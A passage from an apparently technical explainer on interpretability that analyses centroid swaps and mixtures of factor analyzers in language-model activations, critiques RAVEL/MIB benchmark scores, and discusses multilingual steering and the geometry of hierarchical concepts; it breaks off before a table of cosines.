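In the worked example all four states have length $\sqrt{17}$, so dividing by the length creates no interaction in $x_1$. If the source offset is (0, −3) instead of (0, −1), the base and the centroid swap still have length $\sqrt{17}$, but the other two states have length 5. The normalised readout $x_1 / \lVert x \rVert$ is then 0.97 for the base, −0.97 for the centroid swap, 0.80 for the offset swap and −0.80 for the whole-state patch, which gives an interaction of 0.34. A model that reads topic from the centroid alone can therefore still show a small interaction of this kind.

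An activation's length matters even though every component rescales its input, because the layers add their outputs to the unscaled sum. If a swap doubles the activation's length, each later layer's contribution changes its direction only about half as much. *Selective Steering* (2026) lists three consequences of distorted lengths: activations outside their expected range, errors that build up across layers, and a steering strength that varies with the layer and the prompt.

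*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates the effects of direction and length by comparing ordinary additive steering with a version that rescales the result to the activation's original length. Both versions point the activation in the same direction, so any difference between them comes from length. Across seven language models, the paper found that concepts lie mainly in the direction but that length still affects how stable the steering is. An experimenter can also run a centroid swap both ways, but rescaling slightly shrinks or stretches the offset, so the rescaled version is no longer an exact swap.

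### Cause and isolation scores

A good centroid swap changes one answer and leaves the others unchanged, so evaluating it takes two scores. The usual ones come from the benchmark *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It covers five kinds of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with at least four attributes. A city, for instance, has a country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude.

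Suppose a researcher thinks that part of a city's activation encodes its continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". If the researcher replaces that part of the Paris activation with the same part of the Tokyo activation, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

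Write $\hat y_A$ for the patched model's answer to a question about attribute $A$. With $n$ attributes in total, the scores are

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr\left[\hat y_A = A_{\text{source}}\right]$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A} \Pr\left[\hat y_{A^*} = A^*_{\text{base}}\right]$$

where the probabilities are shares of the test pairs. The overall score, called Disentangle, is the average of the two. *SAEBench* (2025) and *HyperDAS* (2025) use the same pair of measures.

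Like IIA, the average of the cause and isolation scores can make a patch that does nothing look better than it is. Its isolation score is near 100% and, if base and source always differ, its cause score is near 0, so it averages about 50%. A whole-state patch that transfers everything has the opposite scores and the same average, though in Huang and colleagues' experiments it averaged only about 40%. An average of 55% is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, and readers need both scores to see what went wrong.

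For the film and sport texts, the cause score of a centroid swap is the share of "Subject:" prompts whose answer becomes the source's topic. Its isolation score is the share of "Verdict:" prompts whose answer stays the base's judgement. For an offset swap, the cause score is the share of "Verdict:" prompts whose answer becomes the source's judgement, and the isolation score is the share of "Subject:" prompts whose answer stays the base's topic. The base and source should differ in both topic and judgement, because if both texts are positive, an unchanged "good" is not evidence of isolation. Of the 16 ordered pairs of the four short texts, 4 meet this condition.

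Huang and colleagues also patch at the last token of the city's name, which comes before the question in a prompt like "Paris is in the continent of", so the same patched activation is used for every question. The equivalent here is to patch at the full stop of "The film was superb." and add "Subject:" or "Verdict:" afterwards. If the experimenter patches at the colon instead, the activation may already hold the answer to one question, and the cause and isolation scores would describe two different activations. The drawback of patching at the full stop, as already mentioned, is that later layers may still retrieve the topic from the word "film".

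In *MIB*'s version of the benchmark, half of the source prompts ask about another attribute, and half are Wikipedia sentences that mention the city without asking anything. The Wikipedia sentences are the harder test because they contain no question that could produce a correct answer by accident. Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute under test, so a single accuracy figure gives equal weight to cases where the answer should change and cases where it should stay the same.

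### When the mixed state has no right answer

Any city in France is in Europe, so a city's country fixes its continent, though the continent doesn't fix the country. Suppose a researcher uses a patch to replace the country of Paris with that of Tokyo. There are two reasonable predictions about the continent:

| Question | Country and continent stored separately | Continent worked out from country |
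|---|---|---|
| Country? | Japan | Japan |
| Continent? | Europe | Asia |

*MIB* treats country, continent and language as three separate variables, so it counts "Europe" as correct. If the model works out the continent from the country, a perfect patch of the country will also change the continent, and the benchmark will record a failure of isolation. A low score could mean that the method found the wrong part of the activation, or that it found the right part but the causal model was wrong.

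The problem is worse for centroids. Suppose the regions are continents and the experimenter combines the Asian centroid with the offset for Paris. If the offset carries the country in absolute terms, the city's country should be France. If the offset records how Paris differs from an average European city, the answer might be some Asian country with a large and famous capital. There is no real city we could check to decide between these answers. RAVEL's scoring would accept only "France", but the people who built the benchmark chose that rule.

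Isolation scores only make sense for content that exists in both topics, such as judgement, tense or language. Judgement can be scored for film and sport because texts on either topic can be positive or negative. Film genre exists only in the film topic. A sport centroid with an offset typical of horror films has no correct genre, so it would be unfair to call the result a failure of isolation.

Content that belongs to one topic needs a different test, in which both texts come from that topic. If Paris is the base and Berlin is the source, both have the European centroid, so swapping the offset is the same as patching the whole state. The correct answers are obvious: the country should change to Germany and the continent should stay the same. This tests whether the offset can carry the country, but not whether it would still do so with a different centroid.

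Two attributes can be hard to separate even when neither determines the other. Huang and colleagues found that every supervised method they tried had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. They treat this as possible evidence about how the model organises its knowledge, but the methods are similar and could also share a weakness.

### Why local coordinates don't transfer

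With an MFA there is a tempting shortcut. The model describes an activation by its region and its coordinates $\hat z$ along that region's loadings, so the experimenter could change the region and keep the coordinates:

$$\mu_i + W_i \hat z \;\longrightarrow\; \mu_j + W_j \hat z$$

Keeping a text's coordinates while changing its region is not a centroid swap, because each region has its own loadings. The first loading of the film region might run from comedy to horror, and the first loading of the sport region from football to tennis. Keeping the first coordinate at 2 would then turn a strongly horror-like film text into a strongly tennis-like sport text, only because both loadings come first.

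Like the order, the rotation of each region's loadings is arbitrary. As the previous section explained, rotating them leaves the fit unchanged, and each region's loadings can be rotated independently of the others. Replacing $W_j$ with $W_j Q$ turns the new state into $\mu_j + W_j Q \hat z$. If $\hat z = (1, 0)$ and $Q$ is a quarter turn, the offset moves from one loading direction to the other. Two MFAs that fit the data equally well can therefore give different results for the same swap.

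This problem can affect benchmark tests. When Shafran and colleagues ran MFA on *MIB*, they trained a mask over the identity of the most likely region and the coordinates within it, and the mask determined which of these to take from the source. The problem occurs if base and source fall in different regions and the mask takes the identity from one and the coordinates from the other.

Keeping the offset as a vector avoids this problem, because the state $\mu_j + r_b$ doesn't depend on how the loadings are rotated. It also keeps the part of the offset that the loadings fail to describe. The swapped state is then well defined, but the offset may not mean the same thing in the new topic. A direction that separates comedy from horror among film texts might separate nothing among sport texts. The swap is a way to test whether the meaning carries over.

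### Controls

The simplest control uses two texts on the same topic. They share a centroid, so the centroid swap adds zero, and any change in the output means there is a bug. The whole-state patch is more informative because it replaces one film text's activation with another's, and the subject should stay "film" while the verdict follows the source. Every patched state is a real activation, so if the subject changes, the labels or the regions are wrong, and there's little point in going on to mixed states.

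A second control replaces $\mu_j - \mu_i$ with a different vector of the same length, to test whether the size of the move is enough by itself to produce the effect. A random direction makes this a weak control. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama2-7B's, a random vector of length 10 typically moves the activation by only about 10/64, or 0.16, along any particular direction, so it usually has little effect along the directions that later layers use. The difference between the centroids of two unrelated topics, such as cooking and politics, is a fairer comparison after rescaling, because it lies among directions in which activations vary.

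A patch that does nothing is also a useful baseline. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) tested interventions on GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. For one of the two target variables, the learned intervention scored 80.1%, a whole-vector swap 77.2% and a random subspace 40.5%. For the other, doing nothing scored within a point of the maximum, as did every method except the whole-vector swap, so those near-perfect scores are not evidence that the methods worked.

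The centroids should also come from texts that don't appear in the test, because a text that helps to define its own centroid pulls that centroid towards itself. The effect is negligible with thousands of texts but large with only three film texts. Leaving out text 2 moves the film centroid from (2, 2) to (2, 1), and text 2's offset grows from (0, 2) to (0, 3).

New texts on the same topics are still an easy test. RAVEL has one split with new prompts about familiar entities and another with familiar prompts about new entities. Probes trained on Llama2-7B identified a city's country with 100% accuracy in new prompts but 78% for new cities. For the city's language, accuracy was 100% in new prompts and 60% for new cities. A topic can't be held out completely, because swapping in its centroid requires texts on that topic. But an experimenter can choose the layer, the token and the number of regions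 using some pairs of topics, and report results only on other pairs.

The remaining controls address the worry that no real text would produce the mixed state. The easiest is to compare the length of $\mu_j + r_b$ with the lengths of real activations at that layer.

An MFA assigns a probability density to any activation, which allows a finer check. This density is the denominator in the formula for the responsibilities.

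Suppose the film region varies mostly along the second coordinate, with variances (0.25, 1.25), and the sport region mostly along the first, with variances (1.25, 0.25). Text 2's offset (0, 2) is fairly ordinary for a film text. Its squared distance from the film centroid, divided by the region's variance along that coordinate, is 4/1.25 = 3.2. Around the sport centroid, the same offset has a scaled squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16, and its density under the sport region's Gaussian is about 600 times lower than under the film region's. The experimenter can compare such densities with those of real activations held out from the MFA's training, and repeat the analysis without the most unlikely swaps.

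A state can pass this check and still be unlike any that real text produces, because each region's density is highest at its centroid, and there may be no text at that point. A low density is a good reason to distrust a swap. Even when the density is high, the model may respond to the mixed state in ways it never responds to real text.

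## What have centroid swaps shown in language models?

The most direct evidence comes from Shafran and colleagues, who fitted MFAs to the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then used the MFAs to swap parts of activations on two tasks from *MIB*.

On the RAVEL task, each prompt asks for a city's continent, country or language, and the swap has to replace one of these attributes without changing the other two. On the multiple-choice task, a prompt states that a box is brown, asks what colour the box is, and lists four lettered options. The causal model first computes the position of the right option (say, fourth) and then looks up the letter at that position (D). The swap has to replace only the position. If the right option is second in the source prompt, the patched model should answer with the second letter in the base prompt, B, even when the options in the source prompt have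 different letters.

The benchmark's baseline experiments patch one token at a time. In RAVEL, they patch either the last token of the city's name or the last token of the prompt. In multiple choice, they patch either the letter of the correct option or the last token. Each layer gets the score of its better token, and the headline score comes from the best layer.

### How the mask chooses what to swap

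Shafran and colleagues trained a mask to select which parts of an activation's MFA description (its region and its coordinates within that region) came from the source. They trained it to make the language model's answers match the causal model's as often as possible. The experimenter therefore doesn't decide in advance whether to swap the centroid, some coordinates or both.

They fitted these MFAs, one per layer, to the benchmark's own training data, with far fewer regions than the MFAs described earlier. For RAVEL they tried 25 or 50 regions with 10 or 20 loadings per region, and for multiple choice 100 or 250 regions with 25 or 50 loadings per region. They reported the best combination.

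The table gives the share of swaps that produced the predicted answer. The PCA and sparse autoencoder columns use the same kind of mask over those methods' features, and "raw coordinates" means a mask over the activation's own entries. DAS, explained in a later section, trains a subspace for each variable. The whole-state column comes from *MIB* and the others from Shafran and colleagues.

| Model and variable | Whole state | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Raw coordinates | MFA | DAS |
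|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 62 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 69.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 57 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, option position | 77 | 77.9 | 64.9 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 62 | 74.0 | 70.6 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57 | 57.0 | 56.8 | 63.1 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 53 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
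| Llama, option position | 68 | 74.3 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

On RAVEL, MFA beats PCA and sparse autoencoders in all six cases, and the mask over raw coordinates in five. It comes close to DAS, even though DAS learns its directions from the causal model and MFA only selects among directions it already has. MFA's half-point lead over DAS on Llama's continent task should be discounted, because *MIB* reports a score of 83 for DAS on that task.

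Other methods had already scored higher on Llama. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on a competition that used the same benchmark. A variant of DAS with a nonlinear step in training scored 89 on continent, 79 on country and 79 on language on Llama, 7 to 16 points above MFA. They warn that nonlinear methods can be flexible enough to find variables the model doesn't contain.

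### Centroids alone

When the mask could select only centroids, Gemma's RAVEL scores held at 86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country, but its multiple-choice score fell from 80 to 39. Shafran and colleagues concluded that regional information carries the RAVEL variables, while finer variables, such as the option's position, depend on variation within regions.

Another of their experiments makes the first half of that conclusion hard to accept. They fitted a single factor analyzer, an MFA with one region. Base and source then always share a centroid, so swapping centroids does nothing, and any effect must come from swapping the coordinates. On RAVEL, the single analyzer scored the same as the full MFA.

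At face value, then, swapping only centroids works as well as swapping with no centroids available. This is less paradoxical than it sounds. For any mixture with overall mean $m$, the total covariance of the activations is

$$C_{\text{total}} = \sum_k \pi_k (\mu_k - m)(\mu_k - m)^\top + \sum_k \pi_k C_k$$

The first term is the spread of the centroids and the second is the average spread within regions. A mixture represents the first term with its centroids. A single analyzer has only one centroid, so it must represent that spread with its loadings, and it has enough of them if the mixture's centroids differ mainly along ten or twenty directions.

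The six invented points show how this affects a swap. Suppose text 3, a negative film text at (3, 1), is the base, and text 4, a positive sport text at (7, 3), is the source. With two regions, the centroid swap moves text 3 to (9, 1). With one region centred on (5, 2) and a single loading along the first coordinate, taking the source's coordinate moves text 3 to (7, 1), ignoring the small shrinkage from the noise term. Both swaps change the subject to "sport" and leave the verdict at "bad". For the same model, an analyst using two regions would therefore report that the centroid carries the topic, while an analyst using one region would report that the offset does.

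The claim that the centroid carries the continent therefore depends on both the model and the method used to divide up its activations. Together, the two results could support at most the claim that a few high-variance directions carry the continent, whichever part of the decomposition contains them.

Even that is doubtful, because PCA also finds a few global directions of large variance, and it scored 70 on Gemma's continent task. A single factor analyzer differs from PCA mainly in how it models noise, which is unlikely to account for a 16-point difference by itself.

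### What does an untouched model score on RAVEL?

The main results of *MIB* include no row for a model that nobody patches, but the design of the task implies one. Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute under test and half ask about another attribute. The benchmark drops every example that the model gets wrong without a patch. An untouched model is therefore right on the whole second half, where the answer should stay the same. On the first half it is right whenever the two cities happen to share the attribute. If they do so in a fraction $s$ of these pairs, the untouched score is

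$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2}$$

The last layers give a way to estimate $s$, because patching there should do little better than not patching. At the city's name, almost no attention steps remain to carry a change to the end of the prompt. At the last token, the activation already encodes the word the model is about to produce. When the answer is supposed to change, the source prompt either asks about a different attribute or is a Wikipedia sentence, so its last-token activation doesn't encode the answer the swap needs.

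In Gemma's last layer, the mask over raw coordinates scores 61.8 on continent, 50.6 on country and 54.6 on language. If an untouched model would get these same scores, about 24% of the city pairs share a continent, 1% a country and 9% a language. Those shares are plausible and in the right order. The whole-state patch's best score on continent, 62, is also what an untouched model would get.

### Why MFA's scores stay flat in the last layers

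MFA's scores stay above these levels. Shafran and colleagues report its score at every layer of Gemma.

| Variable | Raw coordinates, best | Raw coordinates, last layer | MFA, layer 8 | MFA, best | MFA, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 69.7 | 61.8 | 56.0 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Country | 65.0 | 50.6 | 41.2 | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| Language | 58.0 | 54.6 | 44.5 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

The mask over raw coordinates does best on country around layers 15 to 17 and then drops to about 50, as expected if the model has extracted the country from the city's name by then. MFA does worst in the middle of the network, where its score of 41 on country means that the patch changed answers that should have stayed the same. Its scores then rise to a plateau that lasts to the end of the network. In Llama, the plateau runs from about layer 17 to layer 31, at 82 for continent, 63 for country and 67 for language,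 which are essentially the headline scores.

The paper doesn't explain this. The plateau may just be the model's unpatched score on the validation pairs used for MFA, and those pairs may include more cases where nothing should change than the pairs used for the other columns. This would also explain the odd agreement between the full MFA, the centroid-only mask and the single analyzer, since three patches that do nothing would all get the same score. It would resolve the puzzle about PCA too.

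A serious objection to this explanation is that Shafran and colleagues used the benchmark's published code, and the benchmark is meant to balance the two halves. With balanced halves, an untouched model would reach 85 on continent only if 70% of the pairs shared a continent, nearly three times the share estimated above. So either the two sets of pairs differ a lot or the plateau has some other cause. Running the same evaluation with an empty mask would show which. Without that result, the RAVEL scores are weak evidence that swapping centroids changes anything, let alone that it changes one attribute without changing the others.

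### Most of the 39 on multiple choice comes free

The multiple-choice task also has a score above zero without any intervention. The benchmark's sources change the position of the correct option, the letters, or both. For example, the base answer might be D, in fourth place, while the correct option is second in every source that changes its position.

| What changes in the source | Predicted answer | Untouched model | Copying the source's letter |
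|---|---|---|---|
| Position | B | wrong | right |
| Letters | D | right | wrong |
| Both | B | wrong | wrong |

*MIB* averages over the three kinds, so an untouched model and a patch that only copies the source's answer letter both score about 33%. The layer-by-layer scores are consistent with this. At layer 16 of Llama, for example, PCA scores 33.3, the sparse autoencoder 33.7 and MFA 34.0.

Gemma scores 39 when only centroids are swapped, about six points above the score with no intervention. Arad and colleagues list 50 questions in the validation set, so with three sources per question there are at most 150 pairs, and the standard error is at least four points. The single analyzer's scores, 35.0 on Gemma and 34.8 on Llama, are even closer to the score with no intervention. An earlier section suggested that the 39 might mean centroids carry some of the position, but a difference this small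 leaves little to explain.

This doesn't prove that centroids lack the position, because the centroid-only mask takes the region from the source but keeps the base's coordinates. If the decoder applies those coordinates to the new region's loadings, it produces the scrambled state described in the previous section. The scrambling would matter more here than on RAVEL because each region has up to 50 loadings instead of at most 20.

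The regions may also have held very few activations. The training set has 110 questions, each with three sources, which makes at most 440 activations per layer and token, counting both questions and sources. These were shared between 100 or 250 regions. If Shafran and colleagues fitted the MFAs only to the patched tokens, a typical region held two to four activations, and its centroid was nearly a single example. With only four positions, the regions could easily have kept them apart. If they didn't, the clustering presumably followed something else, such as the colours or the letters.

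It is also unclear whether the full MFA's score of 80 reflects any separation. In *MIB*, replacing the entire activation scores 77 on Gemma at its best layer, and 68 on Llama, where MFA scores 70.5. With so few questions, differences of two or three points mean little. The mask may have learned to take nearly everything from the source at a layer where the activation holds the position but not yet the letter. MFA's jump on Gemma from 36 at layer 16 to 80 at layer 17 suggests that there is such a stage. DAS, which scores about 92, is the only method in the table that clearly does better on this task than replacing the entire activation.

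Shafran and colleagues also take the single analyzer's failure as evidence that harder tasks need separate local regions. But PCA, which has one centre and one set of directions for the whole space, scored 77.9 on Gemma and 74.3 on Llama. The single analyzer more likely failed because the position lies outside the 25 or 50 directions it learned.

### Steering towards a centroid

The benchmark scores whether a swap hits a precise target, while steering experiments test only whether moving an activation towards a centroid makes the output more like that region's texts.

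The word lists quoted earlier for the film-genre region illustrate the general pattern, though they are only qualitative evidence. That region had loadings for detective and spy stories, fantasy and role-playing games, and television series. In another example from Llama, a region about superheroes, the centroid favoured "Superman", "Batman" and "Gotham", while one loading favoured "Warner", "Nolan" and "films". The pattern is not always so clear. In a region about bodily organs, one loading favoured "antigen", "genome" and "vaccine", which aren't kinds of organ.

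Shafran and colleagues also report that moving an activation along a region's loadings often favours the narrower words, even when the activation starts outside the region. This mildly supports the idea that offsets keep their meaning under a new centroid, but it could equally mean that these directions make particular words more likely in any context, as ordinary steering vectors do.

The numerical comparison used 250 randomly chosen centroids per setting for steering. The model continued the prompt "I think that" eight times at each steering strength, and GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they matched the region's description. The score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength. The median score for centroids was roughly double that of sparse autoencoder features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at Llama's layer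 8. Centroids also beat difference-in-means steering in most settings. Telling the model what to write about worked better than all of these methods.

However, centroids had to match descriptions of regions, while autoencoder features and difference-in-means had to match descriptions of features. Some of the gap may come from one set of concepts being easier to write about. The prompt also has almost no content of its own, so the scores don't measure whether steering preserves a prompt's content.

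The fluency ratings come closest to measuring damage. Across the four combinations of model and layer, they averaged 0.84 to 0.95 for centroids, 0.94 to 1.00 for autoencoder features and 0.98 to 1.00 for difference-in-means. Interpolation would be expected to reduce fluency slightly, because it shrinks the offset as it moves the centroid. At 0.8, the largest strength tested, only a fifth of the offset is left.

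Shafran and colleagues compared interpolation with addition on 100 other regions in Gemma's layer 18. Interpolation averaged 0.24 and addition 0.124. They took this as evidence that a centroid marks an absolute position, which addition doesn't account for.

This comparison provides little evidence about centroid swaps, because the additive version adds a multiple of $\mu_j$ rather than of the difference $\mu_j - \mu_i$. Adding the sport centroid (8, 2) to text 3 at (3, 1) gives (11, 3), which changes the verdict from "bad" to "good" even though both topics have the same average judgement. The change comes from the component that the two centroids share, which a centroid swap would have cancelled, giving (9, 1). In a real model the shared component is large, so adding a whole centroid moves the activation far along a direction unrelated to the topic.

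### Shifting between languages

Before MFA was used on language models, *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) gave a much cleaner example of adding the difference between two centroids. The paper studies XLM-R, a model trained to fill in masked words in 100 languages, and treats each of 88 of these languages as a region. The language labels are uncontroversial, and each mean $\mu_A$ comes from up to 262,000 tokens of web text.

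Adding only $\mu_B - \mu_A$ to the activations at one layer, to move text from language $A$ to language $B$, substantially raised the share of the model's predicted tokens that belonged to $B$'s vocabulary and lowered the share that belonged to $A$'s. These shares exclude tokens that nearly all the languages have in common, such as numerals and punctuation.

They got a larger effect by also projecting the result onto the directions in which language $B$ varies. If the columns of $V_B$ are those directions, the combined operation is

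$$x \;\longmapsto\; \mu_B + V_B V_B^\top (x - \mu_A)$$

This centroid swap, which also deletes part of the offset, raised the share of predicted tokens in the target language from 10% to 47% and cut the share in the original language from 75% to 21%. The starting 10% reflects words that the two languages have in common. Results varied between language pairs, with standard deviations of 11 to 25 percentage points.

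The gain from deleting part of the offset suggests that the means don't carry all the information about which language to use, and that something in the offset pulls the predictions back to language $A$. Chang and colleagues suggest that some directions encode features of particular words in language $A$ and hardly vary in language $B$, so a pure shift leaves that variation in place as noise that favours words outside language $B$.

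Their evidence on the rest of the offset is more favourable. They restricted activations from language $A$ to the directions in which language $B$ varies, while keeping $A$'s own mean. In the middle layers, this made the model's predictions only moderately worse than restricting the activations to $A$'s own directions. Using $B$'s mean as well made the predictions much worse. Offsets in different languages therefore occupy similar directions around different means. A centroid swap depends on this similarity, because the offset has to make sense in its new region. Nouns, verbs and adjectives also separated along the same directions whatever the language, though this result comes from observing the activations rather than changing them.

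Chang and colleagues acknowledge that similar directions could still have different meanings in different languages. Their main measure can't rule this out because it checks the language of a predicted token but not its meaning. A shift from English to French would score the same whether it changed "dog" to "chien" (dog) or to "maison" (house). In the previous section's terms, they measured something like a cause score but no isolation score.

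The language means may also contain information about topic, because web text in different languages may cover different subjects. Chang and colleagues think it likely that the directions separating languages pick up some of this difference. Shifting activations from English to Swahili could then change the topic slightly too. Similarly, a film centroid built from mostly positive reviews would contain some positive sentiment. Using parallel translations would remove this problem, because every language's mean would come from the same content.

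More recently, *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied eight European languages in three generative models, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers built a direction for each pair of languages by averaging the differences between the output vectors of translated words. Adding these directions systematically changed the relative probabilities of words in the two languages, but had only a limited effect on the generated text.

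Most pairs of directions with no language in common were close to perpendicular, after a rescaling that corrects for correlations between output vectors. The exceptions tended to follow linguistic similarity. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French texts from Spanish ones. Marinov and colleagues put more weight on these exceptions, because directions in a high-dimensional space can look perpendicular after such a rescaling for uninteresting reasons. The overlap complicates swaps, since a shift meant to change one language to another may also move the activation along a direction that distinguishes a different pair.

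## Are broad categories and their sub-categories separate for the model?

Languages sit side by side, but many topics are nested. Film contains horror, and animals include mammals, which include dogs. The split into centroid and offset can then be repeated at each level. For an activation $x$ from a text about a dog,

$$x = \mu_{\text{animal}} + (\mu_{\text{mammal}} - \mu_{\text{animal}}) + (x - \mu_{\text{mammal}})$$

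The vector for "cat" can be written as an animal vector, plus the step from animal to mammal, plus the step from mammal to cat. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) uses this decomposition for images. The step from animal to mammal is part of the offset if the regions are as broad as "animal", and part of the centroid if they are as narrow as "mammal".

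If the middle term is at right angles to the first, a component that reads along the animal direction is unaffected by the middle term, so the broad category and the narrower one don't interfere in what it reads.

### The claim and where it comes from

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, claim that language models have this property. If $\ell_w$ is the vector for category $w$, then

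$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

In other words, the mammal vector contains exactly one full copy of the animal vector, plus something perpendicular to it.

Their argument concerns the model's last step. Each token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, and the model computes the token's logit by taking the inner product of that vector with the model's final state. Adding a vector to the final state therefore changes the odds between two tokens by a factor that depends only on the added vector and the two unembedding vectors.

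Park and colleagues require that adding the animal vector makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between any two of them. If it made "dog" more likely relative to "lizard", it would partly be a mammal vector. Every animal word must therefore have the same inner product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. The step from animal to mammal changes the odds between mammals and other animals, which the animal vector must not do, so the two vectors are perpendicular under a suitable inner product.

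So if category vectors exist, the orthogonality follows from their definition. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model has anything close to them.

The "suitable inner product" comes from whitening the unembedding vectors $\gamma(y)$:

$$g(y) = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma])$$

This subtracts the average vector and rescales the rest so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. A matching transformation of the final state leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. To estimate a category's vector, Park and colleagues take the whitened vectors $g_w$ of its words and compute

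$$\tilde g_w = \frac{\text{Cov}(g_w)^\dagger\, \mathbb{E}(g_w)}{\lVert \text{Cov}(g_w)^\dagger\, \mathbb{E}(g_w) \rVert}, \qquad \ell_w = \big(\tilde g_w \cdot \mathbb{E}(g_w)\big)\, \tilde g_w$$

where $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. This is a form of linear discriminant analysis. It starts from the category's centroid, $\mathbb{E}(g_w)$, and turns it away from directions in which the category's words differ among themselves.

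### The WordNet test

The WordNet database arranges English words in a hierarchy, with "mammal" under "animal" and "dog" further down. Park and colleagues used the 593 noun categories that have at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions. They repeated the tests on 364 verb categories and on LLaMA-3-8B and got similar results.

They first checked whether category vectors exist. They fitted each vector to 70% of a category's words and projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where 1 is full membership, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also fell to about 0. The words in a category therefore share a component, including words not used to find it.

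They then measured the cosine between each parent vector and the vector from that parent to its child, and found it was close to 0 for most categories. But even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with 2,048 dimensions, so they added two controls.

The first control replaced the parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosines moved far from 0, which was inevitable. If the child $z$ and the random parent $p$ are unrelated, then $(z - p) \cdot p = -\lVert p \rVert^2$, and with equal lengths the cosine is about −0.71. The control confirms that a child's vector contains its real parent's vector, but it provides little evidence about whether the rest is perpendicular for any interesting reason.

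The second control used the shuffled vectors. The cosines stayed close to 0, so the orthogonality remained even though the words now had meaningless vectors.

### What averaging guarantees

Park and colleagues explain the shuffled result by the overlap between the word lists: every mammal word is also an animal word. A more general version of the argument starts from a parent $p$ that is the mean of $n$ children $c_1, \dots, c_n$. Write $d_i = c_i - p$ for the step to child $i$. Like any offsets from a mean, the steps sum to zero, so

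$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i \cdot p = 0$$

This holds for any vectors whatsoever and under any inner product. (If the parent pools all its children's words, larger children count for more and the weighted average is zero.)

When a parent vector is the mean of its children, the steps from parent to child have an average inner product of zero with the parent, but each step need not be perpendicular to it. Children at (3, 1) and (3, −1) have the parent (3, 0), and both steps are perpendicular to it. Children at (2, 1) and (4, −1) have the same parent, but the inner products are −3 and 3. Only the spread of the individual inner products distinguishes the two cases, and an average over many parent-child pairs doesn't show that spread.

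The steps to siblings must also point away from each other on average. If all $n$ steps have the same length $L$, then

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 = nL^2 + n(n-1)L^2\,\overline{\cos}$$

so the average cosine between two siblings' steps is exactly $-1/(n-1)$. That is −1 for two children, −0.5 for three and −0.33 for four.

Park and colleagues report each category separately, so the zero average alone doesn't explain their small cosines. But there are other reasons to expect them. Unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.02. The estimator also favours a parent direction along which the parent's words, including the child's, score alike.

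The result also depends on whitening. When Park and colleagues centred the vectors without whitening them, the cosines were no longer close to 0. Critics emphasised this in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They ran Park and colleagues' code on made-up categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same right angles and shapes. They also found them with untrained, random unembedding vectors. Words for joy clustered around zero on the sadness axis, although one might expect them to be negative because joy is the opposite of sadness.

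Their explanation is that whitening pushes word vectors towards being perpendicular to each other, after which any invented hierarchy passes the test. Their example uses three perpendicular unit vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ as the children of an invented category. It takes the parent to be the sum $a + b + c$, which doesn't work because the inner product of the parent with the step from the parent to $a$ is 1 − 3 = −2 rather than 0. If the parent is the mean instead, the inner product is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 for every child.

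Park and colleagues did address the overlap problem by drawing 70% of the words separately for each category, so that a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The real cosines stayed near 0, while the shuffled ones fell to about −0.2, which is large in so many dimensions. Park and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality reflects meaning.

The −0.2 has a simpler explanation. Suppose the shuffled vectors are independent noise and each category's vector is the plain mean of its sample. A child with 40% of its parent's words then has an expected cosine of about −0.21, because the parent's sample misses some of the child's words and the noise no longer cancels. This effect is smaller for real categories because their words share a component that is large compared with the noise. The test on held-out words had already shown that such a component exists, so the shuffled control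 adds little evidence about the angle.

The cosines between siblings are better evidence that meaning matters. Siblings such as "bird" and "mammal" have similar vectors in the real model but nearly perpendicular ones in the shuffled model. Parents and children still have similar vectors in the shuffled model because they share words.

### The 2026 cosines

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, looked for the same pattern at every layer, in a study of 25 vision models and 19 language models. Their concepts are classes from ImageNet-22K, a collection of images organised by WordNet, and each concept's vector is the centroid of its members. Averaged over layers and WordNet pairs, the cosines were:

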